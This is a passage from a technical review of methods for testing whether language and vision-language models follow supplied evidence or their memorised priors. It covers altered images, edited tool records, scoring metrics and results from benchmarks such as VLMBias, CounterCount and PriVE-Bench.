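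If only the altered picture comes from a generator, the model may react to its artificial look. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the ordinary pictures through the generator. For the emblem, the tester would regenerate the picture of the car with a three-pointed emblem, then edit that version to give the emblem four points.

Drawing images with code gives more exact control. A short script can draw a ring with *n* evenly spaced points inside it, and changing *n* from 3 to 4 leaves the rest of the script unchanged. Code can also produce pictures with no expected answer. Wang and colleagues drew plain circles to test counting and coloured shapes to test colour recognition. If a model can count the points of a nameless star but not those of the altered emblem, it probably fails because the emblem conflicts with what it learned in training. The comparison isn't perfect, because a plain drawing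 is also easier to read than a photograph.

### Changing a tool's output

With an agent, the tester can place a small program between the model and a real tool:

1. The agent decides to look up Mercedes-Benz and sends a request to the database.
2. The program forwards the request and receives the real record, in which the field "star points" contains 3.
3. The program changes the 3 to 4, leaves the other fields alone and passes the record to the agent.
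4. The agent continues its work and gives an answer.
5. The tester returns the agent to the moment before the record arrived, supplies the unaltered record and lets it finish again.

The two runs are identical until the record arrives. The agent has chosen the tool itself, and the record has the format and clutter of a real one. Once the record arrives, the runs can differ by chance as well as because of the edit, so the tester should repeat both several times.

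The program has to keep the false value consistent throughout a record and across repeated requests. A record might contain a description that mentions a "three-pointed star", and the agent might send the same request twice. The agent might also find the true number in a second source, such as an image search. It then has two pieces of evidence that disagree, and the tester should analyse those runs separately.

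### Checking the item and wording the question

People should read the edited item before any model does, ideally without knowing the intended answer, because someone might take the fourth point of the star for a reflection. Wang and colleagues kept a picture only if two annotators, who did not know the intended label, both chose it. Alzahrani and colleagues showed each picture to 25 people for a few seconds. The majority answer was right for 98.9% of ordinary pictures and 97.5% of altered ones, so the edits were easy to see.

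Automatic edits of text are less reliable. In samples of their passages, Longpre and colleagues judged 84% of corpus substitutions to be grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. A reader found the intended answer in 82% of the substituted passages and 91% of the originals. Using a language model as the checker is also risky, because it may have the same prior knowledge as the model being tested. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that GPT-4o, as a grader, sometimes rejected answers that matched the passage but contradicted its prior knowledge.

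The question should be about the evidence, without hinting that anything is odd. If a photograph shows a Mercedes-Benz star with four points, the question should be "How many points does the star in this photograph have?" rather than "How many points does the Mercedes-Benz star have?", since "three" is a reasonable answer about the brand. A warning would change the test. When Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were altered and asked them to count only what they saw, accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 percentage points.

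Alzahrani and colleagues avoid yes-or-no questions because VLMs tend to answer "yes". They use multiple-choice questions instead, with options around both the usual count and the altered one, in random order. Small changes in wording can also greatly affect the answers. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with a sentence for the model to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of". The rate at which one Qwen model gave the memorised answer differed by 95 percentage points between the two. A tester should therefore use the same wording for every version of an item, and repeat the whole test with several wordings.

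### Controls

The finished emblem item has several versions. The table shows the answers to expect from a model that uses the photograph and from one that relies on its prior.

| Version | Model that uses the photograph | Model that relies on its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | Three | Three |
| Star with a fourth point | Four | Three |
| Car repainted red, star unchanged | Three | Three |
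| No photograph, emblem named in the question | Three, from stored knowledge | Three |
| Nameless four-pointed star drawn by code | Four | No stored answer |

Only the version with a fourth point directly separates the two models, but the others help explain a failure. If a model answers "three" to the altered photograph and also miscounts the points on the nameless star, it may be unable to count them. If repainting the car changes the model's answer, a different answer after the fourth point is added is weak evidence that the model used the star.

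Longpre and colleagues' alias substitutions are the text equivalent of the red paint. The new name referred to the same person or thing as the original, but the model gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. Strict scoring explains some of these cases, since 40% of a sample of 40 were other forms of the original answer. The rest suggest that replacing a name can disrupt a model's answer even when the facts stay the same.

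Tests that use text also need a control for length, because a rewritten passage is often longer than the original, and the difference in length alone could change the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. With 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of this filler, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters repeated the false capital in 93% of its answers, up from 29%. In some other models, the same filler lowered the share by up to 38.8 percentage points.

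## Scoring the answers

A model's answer to a conflict item can be evidence-consistent or prior-consistent. Any other response, such as "five" or "I can't tell" for the Mercedes-Benz star with four points, counts as *other*. If a model gives *E* evidence-consistent answers, *P* prior-consistent answers and *O* others on *N* conflict items, then

accuracy = *E*/*N*,  prior-following rate = *P*/*N*,  other rate = *O*/*N*.

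The three rates add up to 1. Accuracy here means agreement with the altered evidence, whether or not that evidence is true.

Sun and colleagues report all three rates, so readers can see what kind of mistake lowered a model's accuracy. On altered pictures, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 46.7%, a prior-following rate of 51.3% and an "other" rate of 2.0%, so in nearly all its mistakes it gave the usual answer.

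Multiple-choice answers are easy to label, but free text is harder because a response such as "The document says London, but the capital of France is Paris" contains both the document's answer and the usual one. Sun and colleagues used a language model to judge free-text answers to questions about pictures. They gave it descriptions of the correct and the usual answer but withheld the picture, which keeps the judge from answering the question itself, though automated judges still make mistakes.

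The score also depends on which items count toward *N*. Sun and colleagues leave out server errors, empty responses and answers that the judge failed to score. Leaving out items that the model got wrong before the edit, as Longpre and colleagues did, can raise the score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 original items correctly. After the edit, it gets 40 of those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Its accuracy on altered items is 40% if all 100 count, and 50% if only the 80 count.

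### Two models with the same accuracy

Longpre and colleagues' *memorisation ratio* for a set of conflict items is *P*/(*P* + *E*), where *P* is the number of answers that match the model's prior and *E* is the number that match the evidence. The ratio excludes answers that match neither.

| | Evidence-consistent | Prior-consistent | Other | Accuracy | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
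| Model A | 50 | 39 | 11 | 50% | 39/89 = 44% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 10/60 = 17% |

The 27-point gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that stored knowledge influences model A more than model B. But the ratio leaves out model B's 40 other answers, which could be refusals, miscounts or garbled text. If model B refuses whenever a picture contradicts its stored knowledge, its prior still affects its answers. Model A's 39 prior-consistent answers are ambiguous too, because a model that cannot distinguish the points of a star may answer "three" by default.

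Counting all the other answers as prior-consistent, and then all as evidence-consistent, shows how much they matter. Jeripity Venkata (2026) did this in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a study of five models that had committed to an answer before reading a false statement. The main finding, that models resist false statements more when the fact is well known, held under both counts. In the invented example, model A's ratio would lie between 39% and 50%, and model B's between 10% and 50%. Model B is therefore less tied to its prior only if most of its other answers have a cause other than the prior.

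A lower prior-following rate can also be mistaken for progress. When Sun and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-38B an enlarged crop of the altered part of each picture, its prior-following rate fell by 2.8 points, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 and its rate of other answers rose by 8.5. Applying these changes to the model's overall rates raises its memorisation ratio from 61% to 64%, because evidence-consistent answers fell more than prior-following ones.

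Some researchers report the opposite share, the *context-following rate*, *E*/(*P* + *E*). Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, used it to compare 19 ways of phrasing a false claim. For example, after giving a model the claim that London is the capital of France, they asked it whether Paris is the capital and, separately, whether London is. They counted the model as following the claim only if it answered "no" about Paris and "yes" about London. Asking both questions guards against a bias towards "yes" or "no".

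The study included only facts that the model got right in both forms without the claim. Across 16 models, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average, and claims attributed to someone's brother were less so. Two studies that word the evidence differently may therefore get different context-following rates from the same model.

### Measuring shifts in probability

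All these scores use only the model's final answer. The persuasion score ψ(*c*, *q*) from Du and colleagues' 2024 paper instead measures how much a context *c* shifts the probabilities of the possible answers to a question *q*.

The same paper defines the *susceptibility* of a question as the average persuasion score over many contexts:

χ(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) · ψ(*c*, *q*), summed over contexts *c*.

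For this average, each score compares the model's probabilities under one context with its mean probabilities across all contexts, rather than with its closed-book probabilities. Susceptibility is then the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. It is zero if changing the context doesn't change the model's probabilities.

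For example, suppose a model must name the capital of Ireland after reading one of two equally likely contexts. It gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.95 if the context says Dublin and 0.55 if the context says Rome, and "Rome" gets the rest. The mean probability of "Dublin" is 0.75. The persuasion score is 0.14 nats for the Dublin context and 0.09 nats for the Rome context, so the susceptibility is their average, 0.12 nats. Counting only the model's most likely answers would show no effect, because that answer is "Dublin" in both contexts.

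If the question is about an invented country, the model might give a probability of 0.95 to whichever of two cities the context names. If the two contexts are equally likely, the susceptibility would be 0.49 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

Du and colleagues found this kind of difference in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They compared real subjects, such as the singer Adele, with invented ones, such as "Udo König". In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real subjects on 73 of 122 topics with open questions and on 61 of 122 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when the subject and the answer often appeared near each other in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

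The probability scores and the answer counts do not always agree. Questions with a high memorisation ratio had low susceptibility, as expected, but those with a low ratio could have high or low susceptibility. A small shift in probability may change an answer the model is unsure of, but changing a confident answer takes a large one. Du and colleagues also found that contexts whose answer the model gave had significantly higher persuasion scores than other contexts for 59% of open questions but only 34% of yes-or-no questions. A persuasion score is therefore a poor substitute for checking which answer the model gave.

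One reason is that persuasion and susceptibility have no direction. The targeted score from Nguyen and colleagues does, and its general version also takes into account how far apart the answers are:

score = (average distance from the target without the context) − (average distance with it).

Suppose the tester changes the star to one with six points, and the model goes from answering "three" with certainty to answering "five" with certainty. The simple version uses only the probability of "six", so it gives 0. On a scale from 0 to 9, the general version divides distances by 9 and gives (3 − 1)/9 = 0.22. That seems a fairer description of a model that responded to the picture but miscounted.

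Nguyen and colleagues also show that counting answers can miss changes in a model's probabilities. They gave Qwen models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative review, asked for a rating, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. The negative review had an unusually large effect on the probabilities when it came first or last, but the models' actual ratings did not show this pattern.

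These methods need the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Estimating them by sampling many answers is expensive. Both studies also looked only at the first token of the answer, which may be the same for "New Delhi" in the evidence and "New York" from the prior. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) proposes a *coherent persuasion score* designed to avoid first-token mismatches and ignore small differences in wording. The scores also depend on which contexts the tester chooses, so a susceptibility of 0.12 nats means little unless the tester describes them.

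### When the evidence should win

So far, the answer that matches the supplied evidence has counted as correct. But if someone asks for the highest safe dose of a drug and supplies a web page, the page may be wrong and the model's memory right.

Instructions can specify which source a model should use. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from a document containing a false statement, their answers followed the statement almost every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, with the statement still in the prompt, their answers followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The 71% is a failure to follow the instruction, though an ordinary evidence test would give the same answers credit.

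Without such an instruction, the right choice depends on which source is correct. The table shows the results for a model that always follows the evidence and for one that always answers from memory.

| | Memory is right | Memory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence is right** | Both models are right | Only the model that follows the evidence is right |
| **Evidence is wrong** | Only the model that trusts its memory is right | Both models are wrong |

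Each policy fails in one cell where the other succeeds. A benchmark that includes only one of these two cells will therefore give a perfect score to a model that always applies the policy that succeeds there. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) included both cells by altering the answers in documents for 1,294 questions, some of which the models already answered wrongly from memory.

When its answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus kept its answer 58.5% of the time, adopted the document's answer 31.3% of the time and gave some other answer 10.2% of the time. GPT-4o kept its answer 32.7% of the time and adopted the document's 60.8% of the time. When the document was right and the answer from memory was wrong, both models adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time. A test limited to correct documents would have missed the large difference between these two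 2024 models.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) combines the two situations in a score called *situated faithfulness*, the average of a model's accuracy with correct contexts and its accuracy with incorrect ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly from memory. If it always follows the context and reads it perfectly, its accuracy is 100% with correct contexts and 0% with incorrect ones, so it scores 50%. If it always relies on its memory, it scores 60%. If it always picks the correct source when there is one, its accuracy is 100% with correct contexts and 60% with incorrect ones, so it scores 80%, the highest this model can score.

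### How reliability changes the right answer

A model can't look up which cell of the table it is in, so it has to judge how reliable each source is. Suppose a document is right with probability *r*, the model's memory is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the document is right rather than the memory:

*r*(1 − *m*) / [*m*(1 − *r*)].

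If the model's memory is right 80% of the time and the document 95% of the time, the odds are 0.19 to 0.04, or almost five to one, in favour of the document. If the same text came from a source that is right only 60% of the time, the odds would be 0.12 to 0.32, and the memory would be more likely to be right.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, write the rule in a more general form:

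log (odds for the context) = log (ρ_c / ρ_m) + log [ *p*(*E* | context right) / *p*(*E* | memory right) ].

Here ρ_c is the share of disagreements in which the context is right, ρ_m is the share in which the memory is right, and *E* is whatever else the system can observe about this disagreement. For example, a model might recall the same answer every time it is asked, which would be a reason to trust its memory. Without such evidence, the last term is zero and only the general reliability of the sources matters.

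A model can also decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and declining earns 0, then an answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of 2*p* − 1. The model should answer only if *p* is above one half. This matters when both sources are poor, because the better supported of two answers may still be more likely wrong than right.

Pham and Tran use the same scoring to show the problem with rules that ignore reliability. Let π be the share of contexts that are right. If a rule treats every context in the same way whatever π is, its expected score is

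*S*(π) = π · *S*(right contexts) + (1 − π) · *S*(wrong contexts).

A fixed rule's score, plotted against π, is a straight line. A system that knows π can use whichever rule does best at that value, so its best possible score follows the upper edge of all the lines, which curves upwards. A fixed rule can match that score at some values of π but falls below it wherever another rule is better. The argument assumes that changing π changes only the proportion of right and wrong contexts, not how easy each kind is to recognise.

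### Testing the argument with GRACE

Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to test this, using evidence from Wikidata, a public database of facts linking people, places and other things. Each question appears with four versions of the evidence: one with the right facts, one with a necessary fact missing, one with that fact replaced by a false one, and one with the true and false facts together. A false version might list George Washington among the children of the musician Fela Kuti. The model's closed-book answer is the same for all four versions because the question doesn't change.

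Answers are judged against the real world, and the score is the percentage that are correct minus the percentage that are wrong. The table shows results for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The *plain reader* is a single ordinary prompt that lets the model use both the facts and its own knowledge. *Astute RAG* starts from passages that the model writes from memory.

| Method | Right facts | Fact missing | False fact | True and false facts |
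|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| Pham and Tran's system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |

The plain reader does better than Astute RAG with right facts but worse with false ones. Based on the columns for right and false facts, the plain reader is the better choice only when more than about 65% of the contexts are right. At 50%, it would score 3.3 and Astute RAG would score 15.9.

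Adjusting to the size of the disagreement does not avoid this choice. AdaCAD compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the context, and amplifies the context's influence more when the difference is larger. It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays the same if the two sets of probabilities are swapped. The measure can therefore detect a disagreement without indicating which source is right.

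The results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fit this explanation. When the context was false, AdaCAD's average weight at the first token was 0.345 if the model's own answer was right and 0.343 if it was wrong. In 267 cases, the model knew the answer but the context was false. The plain reader answered 19.9% of these wrongly and declined to answer most of the others. AdaCAD answered 69.7% wrongly and got about as many right as the plain reader (12.7% against 12.0%). With correct context, however, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method. With false context, its losses grew with the weight at the first token, but this trend disappeared when Pham and Tran averaged the weight over the whole answer.

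Their own system tries to supply the information that a fixed rule lacks:

1. The model writes short notes about what it knows that bears on the question and the supplied facts. It does this six times, on the idea that it will repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true.
3. The model reads the facts and the notes, and reports separately what each supports.
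4. A classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts the candidates that came from the context for the value of π, and gives the best one if its probability exceeds one half.

The adjustment multiplies the odds of a context-based answer by the odds of π and divides them by the odds of π₀, the share of right contexts in training (25%). Suppose the classifier gives such an answer a probability of 50%, and the user knows that 75% of the contexts are right. The odds of π are 3 and the odds of π₀ are 1/3, so the answer's odds rise from 1 to 9 and its probability from 50% to 90%.

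With π set to 0.25, the system scored 45.3 overall with Qwen, against 29.4 for the best other method, and 35.0 with Llama, against 27.5. Pham and Tran then mixed right and false contexts in different proportions and gave the system the true proportion each time. With Qwen, it beat the best other method by 25.7 points when 10% of the contexts were right and by 21.3 when half were. When 99% were right, the lead was 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

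Only one system was told the proportion, which may have been unfair, but Pham and Tran largely made up for this by picking the strongest rival at each proportion after seeing the scores, as someone who knew the proportion would want to do. A more serious concern is that they developed and trained the system on questions of the same kind.

The system did less well on other data. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, the system with Llama beat the plain reader by 11.1 points but scored −29.1. GenRead, which ignores the document, scored −9.5 by declining to answer 62% of the questions. The classifier was overconfident, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, where the models' own knowledge was poor, the system with Qwen scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4. Setting π to 0.99, so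 that the system relied almost entirely on the supplied text, raised its score to 8.8.

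## Results with altered images

When a picture shows a familiar object with an unusual number of parts, vision-language models often give the usual number. When the object has an unusual colour, they mostly report the colour in the picture. The wording of the question also affects how often they fail.

### Counting the parts of familiar things

The five-legged dogs come from VLMBias, a benchmark that Vo and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It covers seven domains. The researchers used image generators to make the animals and the logos on cars and shoes, and code to draw the flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and grids of dots or tally marks. Most edits make one small change, such as adding a star to a flag or removing a chess piece. Each picture appears at three resolutions, for a total of 1,392 images.

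Vo and colleagues tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models scored 100% on a check with 66 unaltered pictures. On the main benchmark, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual answer the researchers had written down in advance.

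| Domain | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.13% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.44% |
| Chess sets with a piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% |

The overall average gives each domain equal weight, but two of them, illusions and grids, measure something different from the other five. The illusion questions, such as whether two circles are the same size, have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The 50.87% accuracy on illusions also includes the original images, for which the well-known answer is right. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%. The researchers invented the grid patterns, so the models had no stored answer for them, and the misleading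 expectation comes from the neighbouring cells instead. The other five domains all show altered versions of familiar things, and average accuracy across them was only 9.2%.

Stored knowledge may not explain every error in those five domains. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction and an altered one might have 18 or 20, which a model could miscount even with no expectation about Go. Its perfect score on the ordinary board doesn't rule this out, because it could have recalled the number 19. Counting ability seemed to matter for the chess sets, where the three models that reason before answering scored 27% to 44% and the other two about 9%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, so some of the pictures may be hard for people too.

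The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models scored 100% on the original pictures and 25.11% on the altered ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. But the right answer for every altered picture was "no", so VLMs' tendency to say "yes" may explain part of the drop. The counting questions are therefore better evidence.

*CounterCount* avoids several of these problems, partly because most of its counts are small. Its 554 image pairs cover 379 subjects, including a giraffe with five heads and a Japanese flag with two red circles. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families and two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

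Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors. Each question had four options: the right number, the usual number and two others. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, the usual number would have made up only a third of the errors. Providing options made little difference to accuracy, which was 46.8% when the models had to supply the number themselves.

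Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures.

People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, although the comparison favours them. Their score uses the majority answer, which hides individual mistakes, and they had passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they had reason to expect odd pictures. Neither advantage is likely to explain a gap of 48 points, especially since warning the models about altered pictures helped them only slightly.

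Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning in the main runs and limited each answer to 128 tokens, so the results apply to quick answers, though switching reasoning on for four of the models added only 3.8 points on average.

### Removed parts, added parts and model size

In *CounterCount*, the models gave the usual number much more often when the edit removed a part than when it added one. Accuracy was also low when the right answer was zero or one. Such small numbers should be easy to count, but most of those pictures had a part removed. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that models overlook missing parts more easily than extra ones. This seems plausible, since a model can detect an extra tail, but a missing tail leaves only background.

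An added part can still be very hard for a model to count. VLMBias added one leg to each animal, and the models it tested almost always gave the usual number of legs. *CounterCount* tested newer models, and many of its additions are larger, such as giving a giraffe five heads instead of one. Either difference could explain its better results.

Accuracy also depends on the subject of the picture. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures was 20% for insects and other crawling creatures and 82% for buildings. The models gave the usual number for 73% of the crawling creatures but only 9% of the buildings. The strength of the prior may explain part of the gap, since a cottage with three chimneys is unusual, while a spider with four legs contradicts a basic fact about spiders. The size of the numbers may also matter, because spiders and insects normally have more legs than a cottage has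 chimneys.

Results can differ widely even for the same kind of subject. Models scored 78% on altered flags in *CounterCount* and 9.25% in VLMBias. One reason may be that models must count stars or stripes in VLMBias, which can be numerous, while *CounterCount* includes simple changes such as a second circle on the Japanese flag. In VLMBias, accuracy was 11.79% for stars and 4.52% for stripes. Vo and colleagues suggest that stripes are harder because they touch one another.

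Larger models were generally more accurate on the altered pictures in *CounterCount* and gave the usual number less often, but the Gemma 3 family showed the reverse. Sun and colleagues found the same exception in their own benchmark. Accuracy rose from 31.6% in the smaller model to 40.3% in the larger one for Qwen3-VL, and from 27.5% to 37.5% for InternVL3.5, but fell from 39.7% to 30.5% for Gemma 3. Vo and colleagues also found that larger models tended to do worse in two older families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL.

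A larger model may perceive details better but also have stronger priors, in which case the effect of size would depend on which grows faster. Training can matter more than size. Molmo-7B-D and Moondream-2B, two small models trained specifically to count, averaged 36.02% on VLMBias, about twice the score of the five leading models.

### Missing parts, logos and brain scans

PriVE-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, tests more than counting. Its 1,469 altered items span five domains. In one domain, the edit removes a part that the object would normally have. In others, it changes the number of parts, the logo or monogram on a fashion item, or a familiar feature of a common object.

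The fifth domain uses brain scans from patients with tumours. Each scan exists as two types of MRI image, T1 and T2-FLAIR, in which the same tissue has different brightness. Sun and colleagues made the altered scans in three steps:

1. They chose the slice of the brain in which the tumour covered the largest area.
2. They took the T1 and T2-FLAIR images of that slice, which line up exactly.
3. They replaced the tumour area in one image with the same area from the other.

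The model has to judge whether the tumour area matches the rest of the image, which requires no diagnosis. The "usual" answer is yes, because an ordinary scan is all of one type.

The table shows averages for eight models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open-weight models. The usual answer is correct for an unaltered picture and wrong for an altered one.

| Domain | Usual answer, unaltered pictures | Usual answer, altered pictures | Correct answer, altered pictures |
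|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 84.2% | 43.3% | 52.8% |
| Counting | 83.1% | 77.9% | 17.0% |
| Fashion | 66.1% | 68.4% | 29.5% |
| Common objects | 85.7% | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| Brain scans | 53.4% | 59.2% | 34.6% |

The first two percentages in a row would be about equal if an edit had no effect on the answers. They are far apart for missing parts and common objects, so the edits changed many answers there. For counting, the edit lowered the share of usual answers by only about 5 points. The comparison is rough because some unaltered pictures have several altered versions.

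For fashion items and brain scans, the models also gave the usual answer about as often before the edit as after it, but they missed about a third of the fashion questions and nearly half of the scan questions when the images were unaltered. When a model cannot answer the question about an unaltered scan, its error on the altered one is weak evidence that stored knowledge overrode the image. The counting results are more informative because the models were mostly right before the edit.

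Accuracy on the altered scans can be misleading on its own. Gemma-3-12B had the highest accuracy of the eight models on these scans, at 66.8%, but it gave the usual answer for 31.1% of the unaltered scans and 29.3% of the altered ones, so the edit made almost no difference to its answers. The model seems to have tended to call scans inconsistent whether or not they had been altered, which was the correct answer for the altered ones.

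Sun and colleagues deliberately included the reminder of the usual fact in their prompts and describe the benchmark as a stress test. The main results do not include a neutral prompt, so they cannot show how many errors the reminder caused. As in *CounterCount*, they turned reasoning off in every model where that was possible.

In another condition, the models saw the ordinary and altered pictures together and had to compare them. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, including GPT-5, which gained 7.8 points. But accuracy on missing parts fell for every model except GPT-5. Sun and colleagues suggest that seeing the complete object may strengthen the expectation that the part is there.

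### Colour and size

Models did much better on Visual CounterFact, a dataset of objects with altered colours and sizes. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built the colour pictures as follows:

1. They chose objects with a well-known colour, such as strawberries.
2. They found an ordinary picture of each object on a white background.
3. They asked a VLM for the object's likely colours and picked a new one from the five least likely common colours, avoiding close pairs such as red and orange.
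4. They changed the object's hue but kept its texture and shading.

An altered image might show a blue strawberry. The dataset has 575 pairs of colour pictures and 877 pairs of size pictures, such as one where a fly is larger than a strawberry. The researchers asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, about the object in the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about that kind of object in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table shows accuracy on the colour pictures.

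| Model | "This", ordinary picture | "This", altered picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

When the question was about the object in the picture, changing the colour lowered accuracy by 4.2 points at most. Many of the remaining errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. Changing the size lowered accuracy slightly more, by 4 to 8 points, but it stayed above 80%.

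The models made the opposite mistake when asked about most strawberries. The right answer is "red" whatever the picture shows, but they often gave the colour in the picture. On the general question about size, LLaVA-Next fell from 89.5% to 32.2%, and Qwen2-VL fell from 96.6% to 23.2%. A tester who counted every answer that matched the picture as correct would miss these mistakes.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found the same pattern with 469 of the recoloured objects and five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. When asked the colour of the object shown, the models were between 86% and 96% accurate with both the ordinary and the altered pictures. When asked what colour the object usually is, they were above 91% accurate with the ordinary picture and between 17.7% and 55.7% accurate with the altered one. The larger models did better on this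 last test, with Qwen2.5-VL scoring 17.7% at 3 billion parameters and 55.7% at 7 billion.

### Why the results depend on the attribute

The colour and counting studies used different models, pictures and prompts, so the gap between their results may not be due only to the attribute tested. Wang and colleagues offer a better comparison because they tested the same models on pictures with altered leg counts, colours, shapes, directions and positions. Counting was the hardest task. In one run that mixed ordinary and altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B counted the legs correctly in 40.9% of cases, compared with an average of about 75% over all five tasks.

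Models in that study sometimes had trouble with altered colours. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was 15.3 points more accurate on recoloured animals when the prompt included worked examples, so it must have got at least 15% of them wrong without the examples. Most models of that size named the colours of ordinary animals correctly more than 95% of the time. The good results on Visual CounterFact may therefore depend partly on its simple pictures of objects on white backgrounds.

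The same Qwen model's accuracy also fell from 93.3% to 45.9% when it had to say which way an object faced, and from 83.2% to 41.2% when it had to say where one object was relative to another. In the direction test, every altered object faced up or down and no ordinary one did, so the model may be bad at recognising those two directions, whatever the object.

In PriVE-Bench, GPT-5 was right about 85.1% of the altered common objects but only 15.1% of the altered counts, with the same kind of reminder in the prompt. It scored lower on unaltered common objects (72.6%) than on altered ones, which suggests that some of those questions were faulty or that the reminder made it more likely to treat unaltered images as altered. Even so, the gap between altered objects and altered counts is very large.

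A likely explanation is that a colour is visible across most of an object, while a count depends on several separate details. The model can answer "blue" from one patch of the strawberry, but to answer "five" it must find every leg and count each one once. It can recognise a dog without doing this, and "dog" is enough to suggest "four". Consistent with this, accuracy on VLMBias rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds, which may have made the subjects less familiar. The better results with colour are probably not mainly due to a weaker conflict with the model's prior, since Golovanevsky and colleagues deliberately chose unlikely colours.

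### Which models the results describe

The newest commercial models in these studies are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, released in June and July 2026, so the results do not cover models released since the autumn. The main VLMBias results are for models from the first half of 2025, although Vo and colleagues report similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4. PriVE-Bench tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Only small open models were tested on the colour datasets.

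Accuracy is higher on *CounterCount* than on VLMBias, but *CounterCount* uses different pictures, smaller counts and multiple-choice answers, so the difference does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Measuring progress would require running old and new models on the same pictures with the same prompts and reasoning settings.

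## Telling a failure to see from a failure to use

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog may have failed to detect the fifth leg in the picture, which is a *perception failure*, or it may have detected the leg but still answered from stored knowledge, which is *prior dominance*. A sharper picture or a better image encoder could fix a perception failure but might do nothing for prior dominance.

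The two causes can also combine. Suppose a model weighs what it sees against what it expects, using Bayes' rule:

odds of four legs against five = (odds before looking) × p(image | four legs) / p(image | five legs).

If a model's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs rather than five, and the image is 50 times more likely if the dog has five, the odds still favour "four" by 20 to 1. A clearer view that made the image 10,000 times more likely for a five-legged dog would make the odds 10 to 1 for "five". With the original view but prior odds of only 10 to 1, the odds would also favour "five", by 5 to 1. Real models may not do this calculation, but it shows why a single control rarely establishes which failure occurred, since either a clearer view or a weaker prior can correct the same answer.

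### The pattern of errors

The easiest control requires no new experiment, only a comparison of the wrong answers. On the altered pictures from Alzahrani and colleagues, models chose the usual number 39.1% of the time and one of the other two wrong options 11.4% of the time. If a model that misperceives a picture picks evenly among the three wrong options, misperception should put about 5.7% of answers on each, half of the 11.4%. The prior would then account for the other 39.1 − 5.7 = 33.4% of answers that gave the usual number, which is about two-thirds of all the errors.

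The assumption that errors are spread evenly is weak. For a dog with five legs, the options would be three, four, five and six. A model that miscounts slightly will answer "four" or "six" far more often than "three", and "four" is the usual number. A model that overlooks the added leg will count four even with no prior knowledge of dogs. The true contribution of misperception could therefore be well above 5.7%.

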